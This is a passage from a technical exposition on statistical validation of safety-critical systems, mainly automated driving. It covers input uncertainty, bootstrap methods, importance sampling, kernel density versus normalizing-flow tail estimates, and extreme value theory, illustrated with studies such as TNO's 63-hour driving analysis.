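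The output is a single frequency for each combination, without error limits. The frequencies of individual conditions only loosely constrain how often they occur together. Three conditions that each occur in 1% of scenarios coincide once in a million scenarios if they are independent, but once in a hundred if they always occur together. A wrong assumption about dependence can therefore make the estimate wrong by a factor of 10,000. Wiesbrock suggests checking the stated dependencies against data, for example with correlation tests. The railway example leaves out all dependencies between moving vehicles, including the tendency of cars to slow down near a level crossing, which probably matters for collisions.

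A cautious alternative that needs no assumption about dependence is to use the smallest marginal frequency as the upper limit $u_i$, because a combination can't be more common than its rarest component. In a plan of 3,000 tests, the combination of the three conditions would get 30 tests. This is feasible for a few combinations that engineers consider dangerous, but not for all the combinations in a detailed model.

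### Failure rates that vary inside a class

The derivation does not require all scenarios in a class to be equally dangerous. The failure rate $q_i$ is an average over the class, and tests that sample scenarios in the proportions found in real use measure that average correctly, even if all the failures come from a small part of the class.

The trouble starts when the tests have the wrong mix within a class. If the density ratio between real use and the tests is at most $c_i$ within class $i$, the bound becomes

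$$R \;\le\; \max_i\left(\frac{c_i\,p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln(1/\alpha)$$

Suppose a car fails only on flooded roads. If 1% of the tests in the class of rainy night drives have flooded roads, but 10% of the real drives in that class do, then $c_i$ is at least 10. Knowing the exact frequency of rainy nights doesn't correct this error. Extra tests can compensate for it too, but only if the team knows an upper bound on $c_i$, which it can't get by counting the scenarios in each class.

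Most methods assume that the mix of inputs within each class stays fixed when the class frequencies change. Pietrantuono and colleagues make this assumption because they consider it infeasible to estimate the probability of every input. Bishop made a similar assumption about sections of code but called it open to challenge, because dangerous inputs can become more common in a section even if it runs no more often than before.

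Wiesbrock's rule of dividing classes until the failure rate is uniform would solve the problem, since the mix within a uniform class doesn't affect the risk, but smaller classes have less certain frequencies. If the team divides class 3 into four equal parts, each has about five examples in the log of 10,000 scenarios. When the 2.5% error probability for frequencies is spread over the resulting eight classes, the upper limit on each part's frequency is about three times the observed value, compared with 1.7 times for the undivided class. The team needs correspondingly more tests and still has no proof that the failure rate is uniform within each part.

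Varying failure rates also affect how to count tests. Tunctürk and colleagues ran each of their three models ten times on each of nine chemicals. Seven of the chemicals had two or more hazard statements, and the best model passed all 70 runs on them. If these were 70 independent tests, its failure rate in that class would be below 4.2% with 95% confidence. But failures clustered by chemical. All seven of another model's failures were on the same one. If repeated runs on a chemical add almost no information, the 70 runs amount to seven tests, and the limit rises to 35%. When the team repeated its Bayesian analysis counting chemicals instead of runs, the upper end of the best model's estimated failure probability over both classes rose from 3.6% to 33.5%.

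## Carrying data error through a simulation study

Dividing scenarios into ever smaller classes eventually leaves too few logged examples in each. Many safety studies therefore keep a few broad classes, fit a continuous distribution $\hat{P}$ to the logged scenarios in each one, and simulate the system on new scenarios drawn from $\hat{P}$. Another log of the same length would have produced a slightly different $\hat{P}$ and a different risk estimate. Simulation researchers call this effect input uncertainty. *Advanced Tutorial* (Song, Nelson and Pegden, 2014) defines it as the variance in a simulation's expected result that comes from estimating the input distributions.

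### What more runs can't reduce

Suppose the log has $m$ scenarios and the team runs $n$ simulations. As before, $\hat{R}_n$ is the share of failures among the runs, and $\hat{R}$ is the value it would approach with endless runs. Over all the logs and runs that the team might have obtained, the variance of the result is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{R}_n) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat{R}) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\hat{R}_n \mid \hat{P})\bigr] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{\tau^2}{n}$$

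The term $\sigma^2/m$ comes from the log and falls only with more real data, while $\tau^2/n$ falls with more simulation. *Constructing Simulation Output Intervals under Input Uncertainty via Data Sectioning* (Glynn and Lam, 2018) gives conditions under which the total error is also approximately normal. Roughly, $m$ and $n$ must both be large, and the risk must change smoothly with the distribution.

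In the simplest case, the team uses the raw log as $\hat{P}$, and each run replays a logged scenario picked at random. Both $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$ then equal $R(1-R)$. If the true risk is 1%, 10,000 logged scenarios and 10,000 runs give a typical error of 0.14 percentage points. Increasing the number of runs to a million reduces the error to 0.10 percentage points, and further runs will not reduce it below that.

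Adding variances assumes the two errors are unrelated and often partly cancel. The inequality of He and colleagues adds absolute errors instead, because a proven bound has to hold even if all the errors have the same sign.

Song and colleagues describe a restaurant chain that wanted to replace the order-takers at its drive-through windows with a few agents in a call centre. The chain wanted customers to wait less than 1.5 seconds on average before an agent greeted them. With four agents, 1,000 simulation runs gave an average wait of 0.99 ± 0.04 seconds, but this interval left out the error from the data, which was about 17 times the error from the simulation. Including it widened the interval to between 0.36 and 1.62 seconds, which extends past the 1.5-second limit. Over 90% of the data error came from one input, the time an agent needs to take an order, for which the analysts had 150 observations.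 More observations of that input would help far more than better data on when customers arrive.

### The delta method

If $\hat{P}$ belongs to a known family, such as the normal distributions, then errors in $\hat{P}$ are errors in a few parameters $\theta$. The delta method multiplies the error in each parameter by the slope of the risk with respect to that parameter. For several parameters,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{R}) \approx \nabla R(\theta)^{\top}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\,\nabla R(\theta)$$

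where $\nabla R$ is the list of slopes and $\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)$ contains the variances and covariances of the fitted parameters.

*Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing* (Huang, Arief and colleagues, 2019) includes a test problem simple enough to do by hand. The system fails whenever a normally distributed quantity exceeds 5. The quantity's true mean is 0 and standard deviation is 1, so the risk of failure is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, but the analyst has to estimate both parameters from $m$ observations.

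Near the true values, raising the mean by 0.01 adds 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ to the risk, and raising the standard deviation by 0.01 adds 7.4 × 10⁻⁸. With 10,000 observations, the typical errors in the two parameters are 0.01 and 0.007. They contribute 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ to the error in the risk, and because they are independent, their squares add:

$$\sqrt{(1.5\times10^{-8})^2+(5.3\times10^{-8})^2} \approx 5.5\times10^{-8}$$

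That is 19% of the risk, even though the fitted parameters are off by only about one hundredth.

With 100 observations, the same calculation gives a standard error of 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, nearly twice the risk itself, so the usual interval would extend below zero. The method approximates a curve with a straight line, which is inaccurate here because the curve is steep. Overestimating the standard deviation by 7%, an ordinary error with 100 observations, multiplies the estimated failure probability by more than five, while the straight-line approximation gives a factor of less than three.

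In a real study, nobody has a formula for the slopes, so the team has to estimate them by changing a parameter slightly and simulating again. Random variation between runs can easily hide the small change in risk. Estimation is even harder without a parametric family, because the team then needs the slope with respect to the whole distribution, which has infinitely many dimensions (Lam, 2022, *Cheap Bootstrap for Input Uncertainty Quantification*).

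### The bootstrap

The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, needs no slopes. It uses the log as a stand-in for reality and asks how much the result varies between samples from that stand-in:

1. Pick $m$ scenarios at random from the log of $m$ scenarios, allowing repeats. On average, about 37% of the logged scenarios will be missing from the new sample, and others will appear more than once.
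2. Fit a new distribution to this sample, in the same way as the original $\hat{P}$.
3. Compute the system's risk under the new distribution.
4. Repeat the first three steps $B$ times. The standard deviation of the $B$ risks estimates the error from the data, and the range containing the middle 95% of them can serve as an interval.

According to *Nonparametric Robust Comparison of Solutions under Input Uncertainty* (2025), most approaches that do not assume a parametric family use the bootstrap.

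Resampling can't add scenarios that are missing from the log. If the team uses the raw log as $\hat{P}$ and the system passes every logged scenario, every resample gives a risk of zero, so the estimated error is also zero. To get a positive risk from a log without failures, the team has to fit a curve that extends beyond the recorded scenarios, and all of the estimated risk then comes from that extension.

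Small samples also make bootstrap intervals too narrow. Huang and colleagues tested nominal 95% intervals for the parameter of an exponential distribution, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. With ten observations, intervals from ordinary resampling contained the true value only 84.7% of the time. A variant that draws new samples from the fitted distribution instead of from the data reached 92.2%. With 100 observations, both methods were close to 95%.

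The main practical problem is the number of simulation runs. A thousand resamples with 10,000 runs each require ten million. With few runs per resample, random variation between runs mixes with the variation that the team wants to measure. Lam shows that for the standard bootstrap methods, the total number of runs has to grow faster than the size of the dataset.

Lam's alternative, the "cheap bootstrap", needs only a handful of resamples. Let $\hat{R}^{*}_b$ be the risk from resample $b$. The method measures how far these values lie from the original estimate, and multiplies the result by a factor from Student's $t$-distribution that allows for having so few of them:

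$$\hat{R} \pm t_{B}\,S, \qquad S^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl(\hat{R}^{*}_b-\hat{R}\bigr)^2$$

This works because, for large datasets, the original estimate's error and the resamples' deviations from that estimate behave like independent draws from the same normal distribution. Dividing one by the other cancels the distribution's unknown standard deviation. If the simulation is noisy, the method needs a slightly different factor.

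Lam tested the cheap bootstrap on a simulated queue, using 100 observed arrival intervals and 100 observed service times. With five resamples and 50 simulation runs per resample, its 95% intervals contained the true average wait 96% of the time, compared with 53% for intervals spanning the middle 95% of the resampled results. The cheap bootstrap's intervals were two and a half times as wide. With twenty resamples, they were somewhat narrower and had about the same coverage, while the other method's coverage rose to only 74%.

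Glynn and Lam avoid resampling by cutting the dataset into sections, running the simulation separately on each, and computing a $t$-interval from the results. This also works for data correlated over time, provided the correlation fades and the sections are long enough. But the sections can easily become too small. In Lam's second example, a computer network with 30 to 60 observations for each input, coverage was 95% with two sections but 38% with twenty, which left at most three observations of any input in each section.

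### Reusing old runs

The bootstrap changes how common each scenario is, but not what the system does in it. A car that crashed in a simulated cut-in with a gap of 8 metres will crash in the same cut-in under any estimate of how often such gaps occur. The team can therefore keep the old results and change only their weights. If it drew the scenarios $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from a density $g$, and $\hat{p}^{*}$ is the density fitted to a resample, the new risk is

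$$\hat{R}^{*} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x_k)\,\frac{\hat{p}^{*}(x_k)}{g(x_k)}$$

The weights are density ratios, like those that corrected the cat and dog tests.

The density $g$ can be the original $\hat{p}$, but teams often use importance sampling, choosing a $g$ that produces many more dangerous scenarios. Suppose a crash scenario has a density of 0.002 under $\hat{p}$ and 0.1 under $g$. It counts as 0.02 of a crash in the original estimate. If a resample raises the 0.002 to 0.003, the scenario counts as 0.03 of a crash, and the team doesn't have to simulate it again.

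Huang and colleagues use this method to compute every bootstrap result from the original runs, so assessing the data error requires no extra simulation. If a new density is much larger than $g$ somewhere, a few runs receive very large weights and the result becomes unstable. Huang and colleagues consider this acceptable because the instability also indicates that the fitted distribution is unreliable. A problem that is harder to notice is that reweighting can't reveal a failure in a part of the scenario space that none of the original runs visited.

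### Self-driving tests with the data error included

On their test problem with the threshold at 5, Huang and colleagues compared nominal 95% intervals with and without the data error. They repeated the comparison 10,000 times for each sample size, using 1,000 bootstrap samples and 10,000 simulation runs.

| Observations | True risk inside interval, data error ignored | True risk inside interval, data error included | Average width, ignored | Average width, included |
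|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | 94.3% | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 94.4% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10,000 | 19.0% | 94.9% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Ignoring the data error would have produced "95%" intervals that missed the true value at least four times out of five. Intervals computed with an exact formula for the risk had the same widths as the reweighted ones, so reusing the runs lost almost no accuracy. With 10,000 observations, the delta method and the bootstrap give intervals of nearly the same width, but with 100 observations the bootstrap intervals are on average about six times as wide as the delta method's.

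Huang and colleagues then applied the method to a simulated automated vehicle. Another car, driving at 30 metres per second, changes into the vehicle's lane, and a crash occurs if the distance between them reaches zero. They took 12,304 real lane changes at similar speeds from a large field study. They fitted one exponential distribution to the inverse of the gap and another to the inverse of the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. They then ran 100,000 simulations, drawing mostly dangerous lane changes and weighting the results to correct for this.

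Including the data error raised the upper limit on the crash probability to roughly 1.5 times the limit from simulation error alone. The simulation error shrank with more runs, but the interval for the data error stayed about the same width.

It may seem odd that more than 12,000 observations leave so much uncertainty about a distribution with a single parameter. The reason is that crashes lie far out in the tail. With $m$ observations, the relative error in an exponential distribution's rate is $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.9% here. By the delta method, the relative error in the probability $q$ of exceeding a high threshold is

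$$\frac{\ln(1/q)}{\sqrt{m}}$$

For an event with a probability of one in a million, this is about 12%.

Still, 12% is very precise for an event that a log of this size would probably not contain. Without any assumption about the distribution's shape, 12,304 observations with no such event show only that its probability is below 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. The rest of the precision comes from assuming that the exponential curve is still correct in the tail. Huang and colleagues state this assumption and leave nonparametric methods for future work.

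### A study with 63 hours of driving

De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), of the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, avoid choosing a parametric family in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?* Their study adds an estimate of the uncertainty to the method in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, 2021), which multiplies the exposure to a class of scenarios by the probability of a crash in that class.

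The data come from 63 hours of driving in one instrumented car. Twenty experienced drivers each drove a prescribed 50 km route six times, on urban roads, rural roads and highways. Software found 1,300 scenarios in which the vehicle ahead braked, 297 in which another vehicle cut in, and 291 in which the car approached a slower vehicle. Two or three numbers describe each scenario. For a cut-in, they are the gap and the speeds of the two vehicles.

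The system under test was a simple adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles. It brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared. The simulation assumes that no human driver intervenes, so the crash rates are far higher than they would be in normal use. De Gelder and Op den Camp chose this controller because it is easy to understand and quick to simulate, and they do not present it as state of the art.

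To turn the logged scenarios into a distribution, they used kernel density estimation. It places a small bell-shaped bump on each logged scenario and averages the bumps:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{m h^{d}}\sum_{j=1}^{m} K\!\left(\frac{x-x_j}{h}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the shape of the bump, $d$ is the number of parameters and $h$ is the bandwidth, which sets the width of the bumps. A larger bandwidth spreads probability further from the recorded scenarios. The team chose $h$ by leaving out one scenario at a time and checking how well the others predicted it. The team also removed impossible scenarios, such as those with a negative gap.

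For each class, the team simulated 10,000 scenarios from the fitted density. It built a second density around the 200 with the shortest time to collision and drew another 10,000 scenarios from it for importance sampling. It then made 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the log and reweighted those runs for each resample. The figures after ± in the table are one standard deviation.

| | Leader brakes | Cut-in | Slower vehicle |
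|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios per hour | 20.6 ± 1.2 | 4.71 ± 0.52 | 4.62 ± 0.34 |
| Crash probability per scenario | 7.32 × 10⁻³ | 1.88 × 10⁻³ | 9.20 × 10⁻³ |
| Standard deviation from data | 1.52 × 10⁻³ | 1.38 × 10⁻³ | 5.05 × 10⁻³ |
| Standard deviation from simulation | 1.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.04 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.33 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Crashes per hour | 0.151 ± 0.033 | 0.0089 ± 0.0066 | 0.0425 ± 0.0236 |
| Relative uncertainty of the risk | 22% | 75% | 56% |

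The data error is more than ten times the simulation error in every class. For braking leaders, running 625 importance-sampling simulations instead of 10,000 would have raised the simulation error to about 5.3 × 10⁻⁴, still only a third of the data error, so the extra simulations reduced the total error very little.

If $e$ is the exposure, $q$ the crash probability, and $s_e$ and $s_q$ their standard deviations, the variance of the risk is

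$$e^2 s_q^2 + q^2 s_e^2 + s_e^2 s_q^2$$

as long as the two estimates are independent. For braking leaders, 93% of the total comes from $e^2 s_q^2$, which reflects the uncertain crash probability. For the other classes it is 97% and 98%. The team knows how often the scenarios happen much better than it knows how dangerous they are.

The exposure figures also show that the usual formula for counts can understate the uncertainty. If braking leaders arrived independently at a constant rate (a Poisson process), the standard deviation of their hourly rate would be $\sqrt{1300}/63$, or about 0.57. The observed value is twice that, so braking must come in bunches, presumably in heavy traffic. De Gelder and Op den Camp avoided this error by measuring the variation between hours directly.

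If the relative uncertainty falls with the square root of driving time, reducing the cut-in figure from 75% to 10% would take about 3,500 hours of driving. A safer system would need more hours, because its crashes would lie further out in the tail.

### One extreme scenario and the width of the bumps

De Gelder and Op den Camp repeated the analysis with increasing amounts of data, from 18 hours to the full 63. The estimated risk from slower vehicles jumped briefly around hour 37. Shortly before, a scenario had been added to the data in which the car, travelling at 27.9 metres per second (about 100 km/h), approached a vehicle moving at only 11.5 metres per second. This one event changed the tail of the fitted density, where most of the simulated crashes occur.

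If scenarios accumulated at a steady rate, the log would have contained about 170 slower-vehicle scenarios by then, so each bump carried about 0.6% of the probability. The estimated crash probability for the class is 0.9%, so a single bump in a dangerous place can change that estimate substantially.

Once the scenario is in the log, the bootstrap reflects how much the estimate depends on it, because the scenario is missing from 37% of resamples and appears at least twice in another 26%. An hour earlier, no resample could have contained it, and an interval computed then would have allowed for such an event only through the tails of neighbouring bumps.

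The estimated crash probabilities also tended to fall as the log grew, although the cruise control stayed the same. De Gelder and Op den Camp attribute this to the bandwidth. With little data, cross-validation yields wide bumps, which put more probability in the tails and so produce more crashes. They expect the effect to fade as data accumulate.

This effect can be large for the quantity with a threshold at 5. Averaged over all possible logs, a kernel estimate equals the true density convolved with the kernel. For a standard normal quantity and a bandwidth of 0.3, this raises the standard deviation from 1 to $\sqrt{1+0.3^2}\approx1.04$. The probability of exceeding 5 then rises from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 8.4 × 10⁻⁷, almost three times the true value.

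### Why the interval falls short of a proof

A normal approximation gives a 95% upper limit of 0.205 crashes per hour for braking leaders. For cut-ins, the matching two-sided interval runs from −0.004 to 0.022, which includes impossible negative crash rates. The approximation is poor when the standard deviation is three quarters of the estimate, as it is for cut-ins. A version of Chebyshev's inequality does not assume normality and raises the limit for braking leaders to 0.29, but it requires an unbiased estimate and the true standard deviation. The study has only an estimate of the standard deviation, from the same 63 hours.

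Bias is a more serious problem. De Gelder and Op den Camp assume that their estimate of the crash probability is unbiased, yet they explain the falling estimates by saying that wide bumps make it too high. Bootstrapping doesn't correct this, because each resample is blurred in a similar way. They cite Chen's *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances* (2017) for the bootstrap, but Chen warns there that the resulting confidence band is for the average kernel estimate, not the true density. In the example above, the interval would be centred near 8.4 × 10⁻⁷, and with enough data and a fixed bandwidth it would exclude the true risk.

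Statisticians usually either estimate the bias and subtract it, or choose a smaller bandwidth than the one that fits best, which reduces the bias but widens the interval. *Block bootstrap optimality for density estimation with dependent data* (2019) explains that the bandwidth with the smallest mean squared error leaves too much bias for a valid interval. The cross-validation in the TNO study also selects the bandwidth for the best overall fit.

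Here the bias probably makes the car look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer kind of error, but nobody has proved that it always does. If crashes were concentrated in a narrow, common group of scenarios, blurring would move probability away from those scenarios and lower the estimated risk.

A bootstrap interval also leaves out the effect of the choice of density estimator if every refit uses the same kind. A later study, *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2025), fitted both kinds of density to 2,916 cut-ins from German highways. Normalizing flows are neural networks that learn to reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one. On average, kernel estimates gave a collision probability about 40 times as high as the flows did. The flows fitted the held-out data better overall, but when more than 40% of the data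 was used for fitting, the two methods did about equally well on the most extreme scenarios. The true risk is unknown, so the study can't determine which estimate is closer to it.

The calculation also assumes that different hours of driving are uncorrelated. De Gelder and Op den Camp tested this and found no significant correlation for braking leaders or cut-ins. For slower vehicles, the test gave a p-value of 0.023, so they caution that the estimated uncertainty of that exposure may be inaccurate. The bootstrap similarly assumes that single scenarios are independent of each other. However, each driver contributed six trips on the same route, and some drivers probably follow more closely than others. Resampling whole drivers would account for such habits, but it would leave only 20 independent units.

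The estimates of exposure and crash probability may also be correlated. De Gelder and Op den Camp infer from the estimates being unbiased that they are uncorrelated, but unbiased estimates can be correlated. For example, a log with unusually many busy hours could contain more braking and more dangerous braking, which would make both estimates too high. If the two errors were perfectly correlated, the relative uncertainty for braking leaders would be 27% instead of 22%.

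Other parts of a simulation, such as a model of how drivers react, can also be estimated from data. *Quantifying and Attributing Submodel Uncertainty in Stochastic Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (2026) reports an experiment in which intervals that allowed only for errors in the input distributions contained the true value 82% of the time. Allowing for errors in the other estimated parts as well raised this to 87%.

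The abstract of the 2023 TNO study gives an example of a claim the method could support: fewer than 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of driving, with 95% certainty. This is not a result of the case study, which counts crashes and estimates one every 6.6 hours with braking leaders alone. De Gelder and Op den Camp expect to need orders of magnitude more data than their 63 hours for a system with a fatality rate near 10⁻⁷ per hour.

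## Rare failures and the tails of the distribution

In the 63-hour TNO study, one extreme scenario could change the estimated risk because most of the simulated crashes lay in the tail of the fitted density. Measures of overall fit depend mainly on common scenarios, so a density can score well on these measures and still be badly wrong in the tail. The underlying problem, which He and colleagues call the "curse of rarity", is that most of the available data contain little information about the events that matter for safety.

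### A good fit with a bad tail

Suppose again that a system fails when a normally distributed quantity exceeds 5. The team's fitted curve has a standard deviation of 1, but the true standard deviation is 1.05. The estimated failure probability is then 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, while the true one is 9.6 × 10⁻⁷, more than three times as high. Yet the total variation distance between the two curves is only about 0.024. The ratio of the true density to the fitted density is close to 1 for ordinary values but grows towards the tail, from 1.4 at a value of 3 to 3.0 at 5 and 5.1 at 6.

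When a normal curve is fitted to $n$ observations, the standard error of the fitted standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{2n}$ of its value, which is 5% for 200 observations. A larger sample reduces this error, but the calculated probability of a value above 5 also depends on the distribution being normal that far out, and a sample of 200 can't test that. If the data come from a standard normal distribution, the largest of 200 values is typically around 2.7, and only one such sample in 17,000 contains a value above 5.

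The shape of the distribution can matter much more than its standard deviation. Suppose one scenario in 1,000 involves a drunk driver, and in those scenarios the quantity has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. Four out of five samples of 200 scenarios contain no drunk driver, and the total variation distance between the true distribution and the fitted curve is below 0.001. But the failure probability is 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, about 170 times the estimate.

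This problem arose with real data in TNO's 2025 comparison of kernel estimates and normalizing flows, whose collision probabilities differed by a factor of about 40. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp wanted to avoid assuming a shape for the density or independence between its parameters. They described each cut-in by the forward speeds of the two vehicles, the sideways speed of the one changing lanes, and the gap between them. They fitted both kinds of density to samples of increasing size, starting with a tenth of the data, and repeated this 50 times for each size. They scored each fit by the average logarithm of the density at the cut-ins left out of it. They then ran 10,000 ordinary and 10,000 importance-sampling simulations of a driver model that brakes gently at first and harder as a rear-end collision gets closer.

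The flows scored better than the kernel estimates over all the left-out cut-ins. The team also scored the extreme cut-ins separately, counting a cut-in as extreme if no other had higher values of all four parameters, or if no other had lower values of all four. On these, the kernel estimates scored better until the fit used more than 40% of the data, at which point the flows matched them.

A 40-fold difference in the tail barely changes an average log score. If one real scenario in a million falls in some region, a density that is 40 times too low there reduces the average score by only $\ln(40)/10^6$, or less than 0.000004. Scoring the extremes separately helps, but many extreme cut-ins are harmless, such as those with very large gaps.

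The 50 repetitions don't resolve the disagreement either. The kernel method produces the same density every time it uses the full dataset, so its results hardly varied, although a new log would have changed them. De Gelder and colleagues suggest that kernels may put too much probability in the tails and mention that flows may put too little. Choosing the higher estimate is more cautious, but the true value could still be above it.

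### What faster simulation can and can't correct

Suppose a system fails when a standard normal variable exceeds 5, which has a probability of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Estimating this probability to within 10% at 95% confidence takes about 1.3 billion runs if they are sampled from the original distribution. Importance sampling from a normal distribution centred on 5 takes about 2,200, because half of the runs are failures, each given a very small weight to correct for the oversampling.

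Splitting similarly reduces the computation needed for simulations that unfold step by step. The team defines several levels of danger, for instance by how small the gap has become. When a run reaches the next level, the program copies it and continues each copy with new random events. The failure probability is the product of the fractions of runs that pass from each level to the next. If there are five levels and one run in 20 passes each, the product is 3 × 10⁻⁷, but the team only has to estimate fractions of about 5%.

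Both methods reduce the simulation error but do not correct $\hat{P}$. If the true standard deviation is 1.05, the 2,200 runs still give about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, with an error margin of 10%, when the right answer is 9.6 × 10⁻⁷. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026) point out in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* that the standard techniques assume the user knows the distribution precisely.

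Importance sampling can even give the wrong risk under $\hat{P}$ itself. Suppose the system also fails below −5. Runs centred on 5 would almost never sample that region, so the estimate would be half the correct value and look just as accurate. De Gelder and colleagues used kernels to build their importance density partly for this reason. A density that is too wide wastes some runs, but one that is too narrow produces unstable estimates or misses crashes.

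Ahn and colleagues combine importance sampling with a worst case over all distributions near a normal one. They measure nearness by a Wasserstein distance that uses the root mean square shift. An imaginary adversary can do the most harm by moving the scenarios that are already closest to failure. The worst case therefore equals the probability, under the normal distribution, of a failure set enlarged by some distance $u$. If $d$ is a scenario's distance from the failure set and $\delta$ is the radius, then $u$ is the solution of

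$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}\left[d^2\,;\; d\le u\right]=\delta^2$$

The left side adds up the squared distances of the scenarios that the adversary moves. Ahn and colleagues use the same importance samples to find $u$ and to compute the probability of the enlarged set. In a two-dimensional test with ten million samples, they estimated a worst case of 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 0.04%, compared with 20% for ordinary sampling.

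The method computes the worst case very efficiently, but the worst case can be far above the true failure probability. In the example with a threshold of 5, the true distribution has a standard deviation of 1.05, and a radius of 0.05 is just large enough to include it. Solving the equation for that radius gives a worst case of 9.4 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 1,000 times the true probability.

The gap between the worst-case probability of failure and the probability under a normal distribution widens as failures become rarer. Ahn and colleagues prove that as the distance $r$ to the failure set grows, the worst-case probability eventually falls no faster than $\delta^2/r^2$, where $\delta$ is the radius of the ambiguity set. With a failure threshold of 10 and a radius of 0.001, the probability under the normal distribution is 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, but the worst case is above 10⁻⁸. Their method also requires a convex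 failure set, so it doesn't cover a system that fails both above 5 and below −5.

### Scenarios with an estimated probability of zero

Reweighting can't correct for a scenario that $\hat{P}$ gives zero probability, because the density ratio is infinite. Someone has to add the scenario to the simulator.

A raw log used as $\hat{P}$ gives zero probability to everything beyond its most extreme observation. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied how this affects failures that occur when a sum of independent quantities exceeds a limit, as when several small delays add up. They removed the top 0.1% of each quantity's distribution and recalculated a failure probability that had been about 10⁻⁵. Nearly all of that probability disappeared for two heavy-tailed distributions, while the error was much smaller for normal quantities.

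With heavy tails, failures usually occur because one enormous quantity pushes the sum over the limit, and truncation removes exactly those values. With light tails, failures tend to occur because many quantities are somewhat larger than usual, and such values are common enough to appear in a log.

Heavy-tailed problems need far more data than light-tailed ones. For a sum of ten quantities and a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵, 1,000 observations gave reasonable estimates in the light-tailed cases, but even 100,000 gave estimates that were far too low in the heavy-tailed ones. In a heavy-tailed problem with the same failure probability, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time, even with a million observations.

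The good results for light tails depend on adding up several quantities. If failure instead occurs when a single quantity exceeds 5, a raw log with no value above 5 gives an estimated failure probability of zero, whatever the shape of the tail.

### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory replaces the missing part of the log with a curve fitted to its largest values. In the peaks-over-threshold method, the analyst picks a high threshold $u$ and considers only observations above it. If $u$ is high enough, the excess over the threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

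$$P(X>u+y \mid X>u) \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The parameter $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets the shape. A positive $\xi$ means a heavy tail, $\xi=0$ means an exponential tail, and a negative $\xi$ means that the quantity has a largest possible value. Multiplying the fitted probability of exceeding a level above $u$ by the share of observations above $u$ gives the overall probability of exceeding that level. The other common method fits a related distribution to the most extreme value in each block of time. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) uses this method for crash risk.

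The theory requires the observations to come from one distribution and be independent, or nearly so. The tail must be regular enough to approach a limiting shape, as the tails of most textbook distributions do. The threshold must be high enough for the tail to be close to that shape, yet low enough to leave enough data.

Suppose a team has 10,000 observations of the standard normal quantity and fits the curve to the top 5%, using the amount by which each exceeds 1.645. A generalized Pareto curve with the same mean and variance as these excesses has a shape parameter of about −0.13. With 500 excesses, the standard error of the fitted shape is about 0.04. The table varies the shape in steps of one standard error and keeps the average excess fixed. The true probability that the quantity exceeds 5 is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

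| Fitted shape | Largest possible value | Estimated probability of exceeding 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.17 | 4.5 | 0 |
| −0.13 | 5.3 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| −0.09 | 6.7 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| −0.05 | 10.4 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

A shape of −0.13 makes the estimate more than 2,000 times too low. A shape one standard error lower implies that failure is impossible, while one standard error higher happens to give almost the right answer. The 95th percentile is too low a threshold because the normal tail approaches its limiting shape of zero very slowly. Raising the threshold to the 99.9th percentile would reduce the bias but leave only ten observations above it.

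Huang, Lam and Liu found that more data can make this problem worse. They fitted generalized Pareto tails within a bootstrap to estimate a failure probability of 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ in a heavy-tailed problem. When they fitted the top 5% of the data by maximum likelihood, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 27% of the time with 100,000 observations and never with a million, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate. Fitting only the top 0.5% of the million observations raised the coverage to 97%. These percentages are rough because they come from only 30 repetitions. In practice, nobody knows the true value, so nobody can compare coverage to find the better threshold.

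They advise estimating the tail's shape first, as a warning sign. If the tail looks heavy, the sample size should be well above $k/p$, where $k$ is the number of quantities in the sum and $p$ is the failure probability. For a single quantity, this means more than $1/p$ observations, which is about enough to see failures directly, without extrapolation.

Traffic researchers use extreme value theory to estimate crash rates from near misses. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) fits the tail of the time to collision, which reaches zero in a crash, so the method needs no crash records. According to the review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), Anis and colleagues used a similar method in 2025 on trajectories recorded by automated vehicles on six arterial road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

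Estimating crash rates from near misses assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. That is plausible for crashes caused by braking slightly too late. But a car whose software fails to detect a pedestrian may not brake at all, and a thousand cases of slightly late braking reveal little about how often that happens. The near misses must also come from the system under test, or from a simulation of it, because near misses by human drivers would give an estimate of how often human drivers crash.

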